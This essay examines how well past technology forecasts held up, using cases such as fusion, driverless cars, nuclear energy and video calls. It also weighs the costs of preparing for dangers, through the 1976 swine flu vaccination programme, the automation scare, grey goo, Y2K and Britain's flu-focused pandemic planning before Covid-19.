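Fusion power is the most familiar example of a technology taking longer than forecast. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Physicists at the US National Ignition Facility first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than their lasers delivered to the fuel in December 2022, 47 years after Bhabha's deadline. As of August 2026, no other facility had done so, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), which Commonwealth Fusion Systems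 published to argue that its own machine would be next.

No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. Several companies promise commercial plants by the early 2030s, but Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, reported that some researchers want to see results from a working reactor first. Helion plans to supply Microsoft even earlier, by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), but the industry's record is a good reason not to treat that date as firm.

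Driverless cars were late too, though by less. In August 2016 Ford announced that its cars without steering wheels or pedals would be carrying paying passengers in 2021. This never happened, and Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Some of these cities began with a limited group of riders, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could hail a car from 14 October. In California alone, Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, a monthly record for the state, according to regulators' data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But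 Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Whether driverless cars were late depends on what the forecaster meant. A 2015 forecast that the public would be riding in them by 2020 was right if it meant in parts of one metropolitan area, but wrong if it meant that they would be common in most cities, which they still aren't in 2026.

Nuclear energy came much sooner than the leading expert expected. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) records that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion on transmuting atoms at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in the Otago Daily Times, reported that he had dismissed the hope of releasing the atom's energy as "moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and, while walking in London, thought of a chain reaction. If a neutron could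 split a nucleus and release more than one new neutron, the process would keep itself going. A team in Chicago produced the first such reaction on 2 December 1942, just over nine years later.

Rutherford's error was narrower than people often suggest. In a fuller version of the remark, he limited his claim to the means and knowledge of the time, and the method he had in mind, firing protons at atoms, does use far more energy than it releases. He erred in judging the whole field by that method's failure.

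Szilard had the right principle for a nuclear reactor but started with the wrong material. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, a short history of the idea, credits him with a concept that worked the first time anyone tried it. But a colleague recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Szilard first bet on beryllium, partly because physicists had inaccurate figures for atomic weights, and that his experiments failed. He found the right material only after other scientists had discovered that uranium nuclei split. So in 1934 even Szilard, who had the best forecast of the technology, could not have said what a reactor would contain.

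Solar power also arrived earlier than forecast. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and $0.82 in 2013. Yet Farmer and Lafond pointed out that even the International Energy Agency's optimistic "high renewables" scenario had solar panels generating only 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Their share had reached about 7% by 2024, roughly double what it was three years earlier, so it will probably pass 16% long before 2050. But extending the trend in solar's growth gave a date that was too early. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, and it is nowhere near that level. They had warned that production is more likely than cost to stray from an exponential path.

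These cases are famous because the errors were large, so they can't show how often forecasts are early or late. They do show that a planner can't correct for optimism by adding ten years to every date, because that would have helped with driverless cars but made the error about nuclear energy worse.

### Why trends can be extended and breakthroughs cannot

A technology's price falls through many small improvements by many people. If one team fails, another often succeeds, so the record of past years helps predict the next one. But a breakthrough may depend on a single missing idea or material, leaving no series of partial successes to extrapolate from. For example, nobody could have graphed progress towards a nuclear chain reaction before September 1933.

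Predicting a discovery in enough detail to say when it will happen may also require making part of the discovery. Szilard could forecast atomic energy better than Rutherford because he had thought of a mechanism. Before anyone had thought of one, forecasters could only guess at the odds that someone would.

Even a forecaster who knew those odds would face a wide range of possible dates. Suppose a discovery has a 5% chance of happening each year. The average wait is 20 years, but there is about a 10% chance that it takes 2 years or less and about a 10% chance that it takes more than 45. If it hasn't happened after 20 years, the average remaining wait is still 20 years. Researchers could therefore reasonably and honestly predict for 50 years that success is 20 years away. In practice, nobody knows the yearly chance, and a long run of failures is some evidence that it is lower than people thought.

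Smooth trends also contain jumps. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues to track the best products on sale each year on 29 measures of performance. In 49 of the 63 cases where the best improved by at least 26%, the improvement was over within a year. On average, the first year accounted for 79% of the progress made over three years.

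They then tried to predict which years would bring a jump for 204 measures. A simple model used only the past record of the best products. A fuller one added 20 facts about the market, such as how many manufacturers were competing and how quickly ordinary products were improving. The extra facts made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. In one group of 122 forecasts, the fuller model gave an average 24% chance of a jump, but a jump followed only 11% of the time. The catalogues contain no prices or sales figures, so better market data might still help. For now, someone who can forecast a component's average pace of improvement over ten years may have little idea whether next year will bring a jump.

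IPWatchdog (2016) reported on a study of improvement rates that put nuclear fusion among the slower technologies, alongside food engineering. Slow progress makes dates especially hard to forecast, because a small error in the estimated rate can move the date by decades. A working power plant also has to pass several thresholds at once, and a trend in one measure can't be used to forecast the others.

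A trend can also mislead when people apply it to something it never measured. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams turned the doubling rate of coal output into a general law of accelerating progress. He later applied the law to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

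Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that another then takes over and improves faster, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Fisher and Severini call this his "cascade of S-curves", after the shape of a graph that rises steeply and then flattens. If he is right, a forecaster could trust the long-run trend without knowing which technology would continue it. That would help in predicting how much computing a dollar will buy, but not much in predicting when a particular successor will arrive, because its arrival is a breakthrough.

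### Fitting a new device into an old role

Errors about a technology's form have different causes from errors about its date, since there is usually no numerical trend to extrapolate. To plan for a technology, people have to picture someone using it, and the easiest way is to imagine it replacing something they already know.

Wang notes in *Technological predictions* that people were already predicting video calls by 1940. Three decades later AT&T still thought of the Picturephone as a telephone that showed a face, which was reasonable for a company that had always sold telephone service. But people came to use video calling for things that had never been telephone calls, such as lessons and staff meetings.

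The planners also missed the complementary inventions that would make video calling useful: the internet, fast home connections, video compression, and cheap cameras. Most of all, video calling needed screens that people had bought for other reasons. A Picturephone was useless unless the other person had one too, and few people did. By 2020 most people an American might want to see already owned a suitable device, so nobody had to persuade them to rent one.

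Another old prediction assumed that even less would change. Wang's collection includes a 1938 forecast that radio stations would send newspapers every morning to a machine in the home, where people would read them. Radio experts of the day said that only "certain technical details" stood in the way. The forecaster changed how the newspaper was delivered but kept the publisher, the single edition and the morning routine. People do now get their news electronically at home, but the web also let anyone publish at any hour and shifted to other companies much of the advertising that had funded newspapers. A newspaper owner who took the forecast seriously would have invested in radio transmitters and been no better prepared for these changes.

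Small physical details can decide what a technology is good for. A reader's comment on *Futurism's Track Record* gives the example of airships, which people discussed for more than two centuries before factories produced them in numbers. Writers expected them to capture cities and sink navies. German airships did bomb London in the First World War, so the reader goes too far in calling nearly all of these forecasts totally wrong. But aeroplanes soon took over most of the work, partly because airships suffered from wind drag and their large frames were weak. A writer in 1800 could not have known how much these details would matter.

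The best that engineers can build is also a poor guide to what most people will use. On a typical measure, only about 1.5% of the products in the catalogues that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied reached 75% of the best available, and only about 4% reached half. These figures count products on offer, not sales, but they suggest that most buyers don't need the best or won't pay to redesign their equipment around it. Someone who forecast ordinary devices from the leading ones would be badly wrong about what most of them contain.

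Users and institutions respond to a technology, and their responses change it. Employers and schools adopted video calls within weeks in 2020 because COVID-19 had closed their buildings. Laws are no easier to predict. The reader who wrote about airships points out that governments could have regulated medicine lightly and banned the internet from the start. Even a forecaster who perfectly understood the engineering of both would have had to guess which one governments would restrict.

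### Why a detailed forecast is usually wrong

Planners often want detail, since it is hard to write rules or train staff for a technology with no particular shape. But each added detail lowers the chance that the whole forecast is right. Suppose a forecast in 1969 had made five claims about video calling:

- People will make video calls from a special-purpose set.
- The calls will travel over the telephone company's own network.
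- Customers will pay a monthly charge for the service.
- They will use it mainly for conversations between two people.
- It will be common by 2000.

Suppose a forecast makes five claims. The first has a 70% chance of being right, and each of the others has a 70% chance if all the claims before it are right. The chance that all five are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%. So a forecaster can be fairly confident at every step and still probably be wrong about at least one claim. With ten such claims, the chance that all are right falls to about 3%.

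Adding details lowers a forecast's probability less when the details are linked. If getting the first claim right made each of the others 95% likely, the chance of getting all five right would be about 57%. Some features of a technology are linked in this way. For example, a telephone company that owns the network will probably also send the bill. But these links also mean that one mistake can make several claims wrong at once, as happened when video calls moved to the internet.

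People tend to think a more detailed story is more likely because it is easier to picture, even though adding details cannot make it more probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. It is a particular danger when officials choose between written scenarios, including those about artificial intelligence, because the most vivid scenario may persuade them even if it is the least probable.

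Despite this arithmetic, writing a detailed scenario can be useful because it can reveal a problem that nobody had noticed. That problem may be real even if the rest of the story is wrong. Planners go wrong when they treat the scenario as the most likely future and build a plan that works only if every part of it comes true.

### Do futurists judge feasibility better than consequences?

Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* was that futurists are far better at predicting what people will be able to build than how it will affect society. He thought they were also poor at predicting which workable devices would sell. In his view, respectable opinion is less accurate than futurists about feasibility and nearly always underestimates it. A fair test of these impressions would need a large set of forecasts sorted by type before anyone graded them.

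Wise's comparison of old American predictions with what happened is the closest thing to such a test. It supports the earlier claim about consequences, as does the Picturephone. Rutherford's remark fits what Muehlhauser wrote about respectable opinion.

His view of feasibility is harder to test because the scoring favours the forecaster. A prediction that something is possible has no deadline. Someone who said in 1900 that people would one day walk on Mars will not be wrong in 2100 even if nobody has gone, whereas a prediction that cities will lose their traffic jams by 2000 can fail on a known date. Muehlhauser also set aside forecasts that grossly violate known physics, which removes some of the worst errors about feasibility before the comparison begins. Most of the events in the expert forecasts that Mullins checked had not happened, but that doesn't refute his view of feasibility, since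 some of them may have been possible but not worth the money.

It is also unclear whose judgement of feasibility to trust. In the predictions that Wise studied, general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. But when the programmer Dan Luu, who gave Kurzweil the score of 7%, graded a group of modern forecasters, he found that people who knew an industry from the inside, such as Bill Gates, did far better than professional futurists who assumed exponential progress. Luu looked at only a few people, and insiders may do well mainly on questions about the next few years of a business they help to run. Wise's predictions were older and covered many more technologies, and those about a field's distant future may depend on discoveries that its experts can foresee no better than anyone else.

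Any such test also leaves out the technologies that nobody predicted. One reader of *Futurism's Track Record* thought that missing a technology entirely was the worst failure, and listed home computers, the web and antibiotics. Another replied that a 1946 story by the science-fiction writer Murray Leinster had described networked home computers and something like a search engine. But magazines printed so many stories in those years that a patient reader could find a match for almost any later invention. A planner in 1946 would have had no way of knowing that Leinster's story, among all the others, was the one to prepare for.

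## What does it cost to prepare for a danger that never comes?

In 1976 the United States government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came. This false alarm is unusually well documented because the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, soon asked two Harvard academics to find out how it had happened. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) draws on official files and interviews with as many participants as the two could reach.

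### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began to fall ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks outbreaks, reported swine flu in samples from the dead man and three others. Further tests confirmed 13 cases and suggested that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits. Investigators looked for it elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and could trace every human case they found to pigs.

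The virus alarmed experts because it had passed from person to person and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. It was also related to the virus of 1918, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. Based on the dates 1946, 1957 and 1968, some experts believed that pandemics came every 11 years, which would make the next one due in 1979. Fineberg later told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, in *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), that the cycle proved to have no predictive value.

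On 10 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, met his advisory committee on vaccines. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, according to Neustadt and Fineberg, but nobody argued about numbers at the meeting. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked at what point they would switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to storing the vaccine, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already dismissed storage, because a vaccine takes two weeks to work while flu takes a few days to develop, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in the meantime.

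The warning grew stronger as it moved up through the government. In his memo of 13 March, Sencer described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and called for an immediate "go or no go" decision. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". The committee had never said that the virus would spread or be as deadly as the 1918 virus. A member who gave each outcome a 2% chance would have put the chance of both at 1 in 2,500.

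President Gerald Ford's advisers felt they had little choice. One of them called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head", since it would leak if Ford rejected it. On 24 March Ford asked a group of scientists, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, whether to go ahead, and all of them raised their hands in favor. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to see any doubters alone. One expert later regretted keeping quiet, and several thought the decision had already been made. Alexander was not there because nobody had put him on the list. Ford then announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child", and Congress provided $135 million.

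By summer there was still no swine flu. Field trials suggested that children would need two doses. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, and the programme stalled until Congress made the federal government liable for injury claims. Officials reviewed the programme in June and July, but nobody had said in March what evidence would justify changing course, so another month without swine flu did not count against the plan. As long as Ford's advisers told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, he had no grounds for stopping.

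Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died shortly after injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. Tests cleared the vaccine. The CDC had not warned the public beforehand that a few people were bound to die just after an injection by coincidence. It now pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die each day.

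The vaccine caused the next problem. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. More cases followed, and on 16 December the government halted the programme, which had vaccinated more than 40 million people. Early estimates put the risk of the syndrome after vaccination at about 1 in 105,000, which was 11 times the usual risk, and the risk of dying from it at 1 in 2 million. Those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people.

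### Was it a mistake?

Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, defended it thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They put the direct cost at less than $500 million in 2005 dollars, which is tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. They also noted that the 1918 flu appeared at an American army camp in April but did not spread widely until late summer, so the lack of widespread flu in spring 1976 was little reassurance. If swine flu had spread, they wrote, it would have had far more victims than the vaccine did.

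Arithmetic supports that last point. Suppose that a fairly mild pandemic would have killed 1 in 10,000 unvaccinated people and the vaccine would have prevented all of these deaths. Vaccinating 40 million people would then have saved 4,000 lives in a pandemic, with about 20 deaths from side effects. On average, vaccination would save more lives than it took if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.5%, and most of the committee thought it was at least 2%. Fineberg made a similar point by comparing people who dismiss unlikely disasters to someone who advises against insuring a house this year, which is foolish advice even though it will usually turn out well.

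But this only shows that vaccinating people was better than doing nothing. The government could also have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared. Sencer and Millar say the government hurried because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. That was a good reason to order the vaccine in March, but not to decide then to inject it. Fineberg thinks the programme's fundamental flaw was that officials made a single decision about producing, testing and giving the vaccine when only production was urgent.

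Storing the vaccine would have saved little money, since the vaccine itself accounted for $100 million of the $134 million that Sencer originally requested. It would have spared people the side effects, but vaccination would have started more slowly if the virus had returned. Some sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that, with vaccine in hand, they could have planned and carried out vaccination in two months. If they were right, storage would probably have been the better choice, but nobody tested the claim, and the sceptics had an interest in making it. Even Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix is "worthy of serious question and debate".

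Their account of who frightened the politicians is less convincing. They write that the CDC deliberately played down the comparison with 1918 and that a member of Mathews's staff raised it. But the opening facts in Sencer's memo included the 1918 pandemic and its 450,000 American deaths.

The World Health Organization (WHO) chose to wait. Its experts met in Geneva on 7 and 8 April and recommended watching for more cases. For countries that could make the vaccine, the first option they listed was to store it in bulk. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) found that the decision to wait, which looks wise in hindsight, had less to do with a better forecast than with a shortage of vaccine. The company that made nearly all of Britain's flu vaccine produced just over a million doses a year and could have made about three million in an emergency. American manufacturers made more than 156 million doses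 before the programme stopped. D. A. Henderson, who led the WHO's campaign against smallpox, later wrote that the decision was "borne of necessity".

Dehner also found that the experts had played down the danger, partly to avoid panic. Their report emphasized a British experiment in which researchers infected six volunteers with the Fort Dix virus and only one became even moderately ill. But the researchers had grown the virus in eggs, which tends to weaken it, and several experts thought the result meant little.

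Dehner argues that waiting would have failed if the virus had spread. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each peaked within six months of the virus's discovery, before any country could vaccinate enough people. The WHO's good result in 1976 is therefore weak evidence for waiting in general. According to *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, independent reviews of the responses to SARS in 2003 and to COVID-19 both criticised health authorities for waiting for "sufficient" evidence.

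### The automation scare

Alarms about technology have often cost much less, because people only studied the danger. In the United States, unemployment rose slowly after 1953, and many people blamed automation. Some thought machines would eventually do nearly all work. Commentary's *Automation and the State* argued that economic growth would not solve the problem. The economy had grown by as much as 6% a year, yet displaced and unskilled workers still could not find jobs.

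In August 1964 Congress set up a commission that The New York Review of Books said was meant "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Unemployment was already falling, and went from about 5.0% that month to 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014).

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. Output per hour of work had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% a year in the 35 years before that. The commission considered this a substantial increase but not a sharp break with the past.

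The commission blamed high unemployment on weak demand. If each worker produces 2% more every year and the labour force grows by 1%, output must grow by about 3% to keep unemployment steady, unless working hours fall. From 1953 to 1960 American output grew by only 2.4% a year. It calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have stopped unemployment from rising. In its view, automation helped determine which people lost their jobs, while total demand determined how many were out of work and for how long.

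The commission still recommended large changes: government jobs for people who could find no other work, a minimum income for families, 14 years of free education, and a national computer system to match workers with vacancies. It justified them mainly as responses to poverty, poor schooling and racial discrimination, so the case for them did not depend on a jobless future. The minimum income was the most expensive proposal, but Congress never guaranteed one to every family, so that money was never spent. The commission's explanation of unemployment was probably the most useful thing it produced.

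The commission credited tax cuts and other fiscal policies for the fall in unemployment. Those policies increased demand but did nothing to slow automation. If machines had really been making workers unnecessary, extra spending should not have put so many people back to work, which counts against the argument that the government had prevented the disaster. However, the commission looked only ten years ahead, so its report is no evidence about what more capable machines would do later. Three union leaders on the commission agreed with most of the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

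### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, tiny hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Some would be able to copy themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become about 69 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that these replicators could escape and consume living things to make more of themselves, a danger known as "grey goo". He proposed testing assemblers in sealed laboratories and developing defences he called active shields.

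The idea reached a much wider audience in 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that people should give up some lines of research altogether. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published safety guidelines that ruled out machines able to replicate in the natural environment. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, responded to such fears by arguing that assemblers could not work at all, because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put individual atoms in place.

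In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and little interest in building them. It identified manufactured nanoparticles, which companies were already making, as a greater concern. Because a substance can be more toxic as very small particles, the report recommended treating nanoparticles as new chemicals, studying their effects, and keeping them out of the environment as far as possible until more was known.

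Drexler changed his emphasis the same year. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need any free-roaming replicators, so nobody would create grey goo by accident, though someone might still build it deliberately.

Governments spent almost nothing on defences against grey goo. The alarm helped prompt a useful report on nanoparticles, though researchers could have studied nanoparticles without it. Grey goo is less clearly a false alarm than swine flu was, because nobody has built a free-living assembler and so nobody knows how dangerous one would be. The safest conclusion is that active shields would have been premature in 1986 and still would be today.

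### What a false alarm costs

Money is the easiest cost to count, but the totals can mislead. In 1979 Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* that people had filed more than 3,000 claims totalling about $3.16 billion, over 20 times the programme's budget. But claimants can ask for any amount, and by December 1978 the government had paid only 11 claims, worth $36,600 in total. Others took years to settle. In 1983 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio was still deciding, in *Varga v. United States*, whether an injection in October 1976 had caused a man's Guillain-Barré syndrome.

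Some of this trouble was foreseeable. In January 1976, before anyone had identified the Fort Dix virus, the CDC proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines. The Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with a handwritten note saying "This is not a problem," according to Sencer and Millar.

Side effects are harder to accept in a false alarm than in a real emergency. The people paralysed in 1976 would have been safe from swine flu without the vaccine, but nobody could have known that at the time. Officials who prepare for an uncertain danger choose to expose some people to a definite risk, so measures that affect people's bodies or livelihoods need stronger evidence than a stockpile does.

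A false alarm can also damage the credibility of whoever raised it. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg quote a television science reporter who said that journalists had seen the CDC as almost the last federal agency above suspicion, and that it had "lost its innocence". They feared that people would accuse it of crying wolf the next time it proposed a new kind of preventive programme. They thought the effect on the general public was small, but admitted nobody had good information about it. The loss of trust among journalists, doctors and politicians was clearer. In February 1977 Califano announced that he would replace Sencer, and many people at the CDC believed he was punishing Sencer for doing his job.

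Researchers can suffer in the same way. In 2004 Drexler complained that the leaders of American nanotechnology had excluded molecular manufacturing from their funding plans, partly because they worried about frightening the public. If he was right, the grey goo scare held back the research that could have shown whether assemblers were possible.

The swine flu programme also shows how one danger can distract from another. The main flu in circulation was a different strain, A/Victoria. To save injections, manufacturers had combined the vaccines against the two strains for people at high risk, so when the government halted the programme, it also withdrew their vaccine against A/Victoria. A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, and Califano had to decide whether to release a vaccine that might cause paralysis. In February, he released it for people at high risk.

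Critics of early preparation also fear that rules will stay in force after the reason for them has gone. These cases offer little support for that fear, since the special law on swine flu claims expired and no country passed a lasting law against grey goo. British road law is a better example. From 1865 it required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle, at first with a red flag. Parliament meant the rule for heavy steam engines, but it also applied to the first motor cars and lasted until 1896. Such a rule can keep causing losses for years, whereas wasting a stock of vaccine is a one-time loss.

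But a false alarm can leave something useful behind. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* describes American planning before 1976 as mostly a reaction to each new virus after it appeared. The 1976 swine flu programme vaccinated twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign had in one season, and helped to make flu vaccination for people at high risk a federal concern. It also gave the CDC a much better system for detecting side effects. Sencer and Millar call this system the programme's "Trojan horse" because it linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome.

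### The Year 2000 problem and the preparedness paradox

People still disagree about whether the Year 2000 problem was a false alarm. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat "00" as 1900 or reject it. In 2000, a program working out the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. Engineers had to search old programs for dates and either lengthen the years to four digits or add a rule, such as reading 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. Then they set the clocks on test machines forward to see what failed.

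The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the Y2K computer problem. Gartner, a research company, estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. These figures are rough, partly because many organisations replaced old computers that they would soon have replaced anyway.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The US military temporarily could not process some satellite images, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. These failures show that the fault was real and could do harm, but not that computers would have failed everywhere at once if nobody had repaired them.

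The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was unnecessary. Some countries, such as Italy, had done far less than Britain, the United States or Australia and came through about as well. So did many small businesses that had done almost nothing. Quiggin thought that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke. Engineers who had worked on the repairs, such as Martyn Thomas, replied that they had found serious faults and that little went wrong at New Year because of their work.

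The quiet New Year of 2000 is weak evidence about whether the Y2K computer bug was a real threat, because we would expect a quiet New Year whether repairs had prevented serious disruption or there had been little to prevent. This is the preparedness paradox. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the threat was real, meaning that a country that depended on computers would probably have suffered serious disruption without repairs. Suppose also that a well-prepared country had a 90% chance of staying quiet if the threat was real, and that every country would stay quiet if it was not. A quiet New Year in a well-prepared country would then lower the chance that the threat was real only from 50% to about 47%.

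In 1,000 cases with this uncertainty, the threat would be real in 500. A prepared country would have a quiet New Year in 450 of those cases, and in all 500 where the threat was not real. The threat would therefore be real in 450 of the 950 quiet cases, so a quiet New Year in a well-prepared country should lower the estimated probability that the threat was real only slightly, from 50% to about 47%.

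An unprepared country is much more informative. Suppose it would have a 20% chance of staying quiet if the threat was real. If the two countries' outcomes are independent, both would stay quiet in 20% of the 450 cases, or 90. Both would also stay quiet in the 500 cases without a real threat, so the probability that the threat was real falls to 90 out of 590, or about 15%.

| What happened | Quiet cases with a real threat | Quiet cases without one | Chance the threat was real |
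|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | – | – | 50% |
| The prepared country stayed quiet | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| The unprepared country stayed quiet too | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| The same, but it had benefited from others' repairs | 270 | 500 | 35% |

Quiggin's argument is therefore the right kind, but its strength depends on the assumed 20% chance that an unprepared country would stay quiet despite a real threat. The countries were not really independent. A company in Italy might run software that an American supplier had already repaired, and countries that started late could copy methods and tools that others had paid to develop. Some countries may also have done little because they relied less on old computers. If such advantages raised the chance to 60%, the final probability would be 35% instead of 15% (last row).

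Even a low figure would not mean that all the repairs were wasteful. A shop could reasonably wait for its till to fail before fixing it, but a bank or a power company could not. Engineers could also test a copy of a system before the date arrived, which gave better evidence of whether it needed repair than the calm of 1 January did. If moving the clock forward stopped a bank's payments, that system needed the repair, regardless of what happened in Italy.

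Swine flu is an easier case to judge, because the vaccine cannot have been what stopped the pandemic. The vaccine did not reach the public until October, months after the virus had disappeared from Fort Dix. Most Americans never received it, and no other country tried mass vaccination, yet no pandemic occurred anywhere.

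## What happens when the danger comes in a different form?

Britain had planned for an influenza pandemic, but the one that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus. The country had seemed well prepared, ranking second in the world in the 2019 Global Health Security Index. By June 2023 its official death toll from Covid-19 was over 225,000. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

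### What the planners assumed

The Department of Health published its influenza strategy in 2011, after the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009–10. It was the government's only pandemic strategy, and nobody updated it before Covid-19 arrived. The department assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of the sick would die. In a population of 67 million, that means 837,500 deaths. The department wanted public services to be ready for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks.

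The planners did not underestimate how bad a pandemic could be. Their figure for deaths is more than three times the official toll from Covid-19, although lockdowns and vaccines kept that toll down. But they had no plan for stopping the virus. They thought containing it would almost certainly be impossible, either abroad or on arrival, and that local measures could not be relied on even to buy time. Under their plan, the government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal.

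This was a fairly reasonable view of flu, which typically passes from one person to the next in about three days, leaving little time to find contacts. The original Covid-19 virus took roughly five. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that giving up on containment was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, so he was not neutral. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought officials had paid too little attention to stopping a pandemic, but that they also needed a plan in case they couldn't. The two errors are hard to separate, since planners probably gave up on containment because they were thinking about flu.

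### Two scenarios with a gap between them

Risk assessors in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, described each danger with a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", which was supposed to be challenging but plausible. They had two such scenarios for infectious disease.

| Year | Flu pandemic: deaths | Flu pandemic: other casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: other casualties |
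|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The figures for an emerging disease came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002–03 and killed nearly 10% of them. In 2013 an expert committee advised that an outbreak of this kind was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The Department of Health then used SARS as its only model, and so planned only for small outbreaks. Hallett calls this reliance on SARS a significant error.

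In the 2019 assessment, the flu scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the emerging disease scenario, and Covid-19's death toll fell between the two. The assessors assumed that basic contact tracing would control an outbreak of an emerging disease, and they left countermeasures out of the flu scenario because the effect would depend on the virus. Neither scenario required anyone to work out how to trace the contacts of many thousands of people.

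Officials believed they could adapt the flu plan to other diseases, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The risk assessments repeatedly mentioned a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for a copy, never received one, and was not convinced that it had ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. That was a real constraint, but one extra scenario, a coronavirus that spread as widely as flu, would have exposed the gap. That scenario is easy to choose in hindsight, and planners could not have known that a coronavirus would come next, but they had good reason to consider one. Some government departments argued that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. But in 2017 the World Health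 Organization had listed SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, among the diseases most urgently needing research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease.

### What the exercises had revealed

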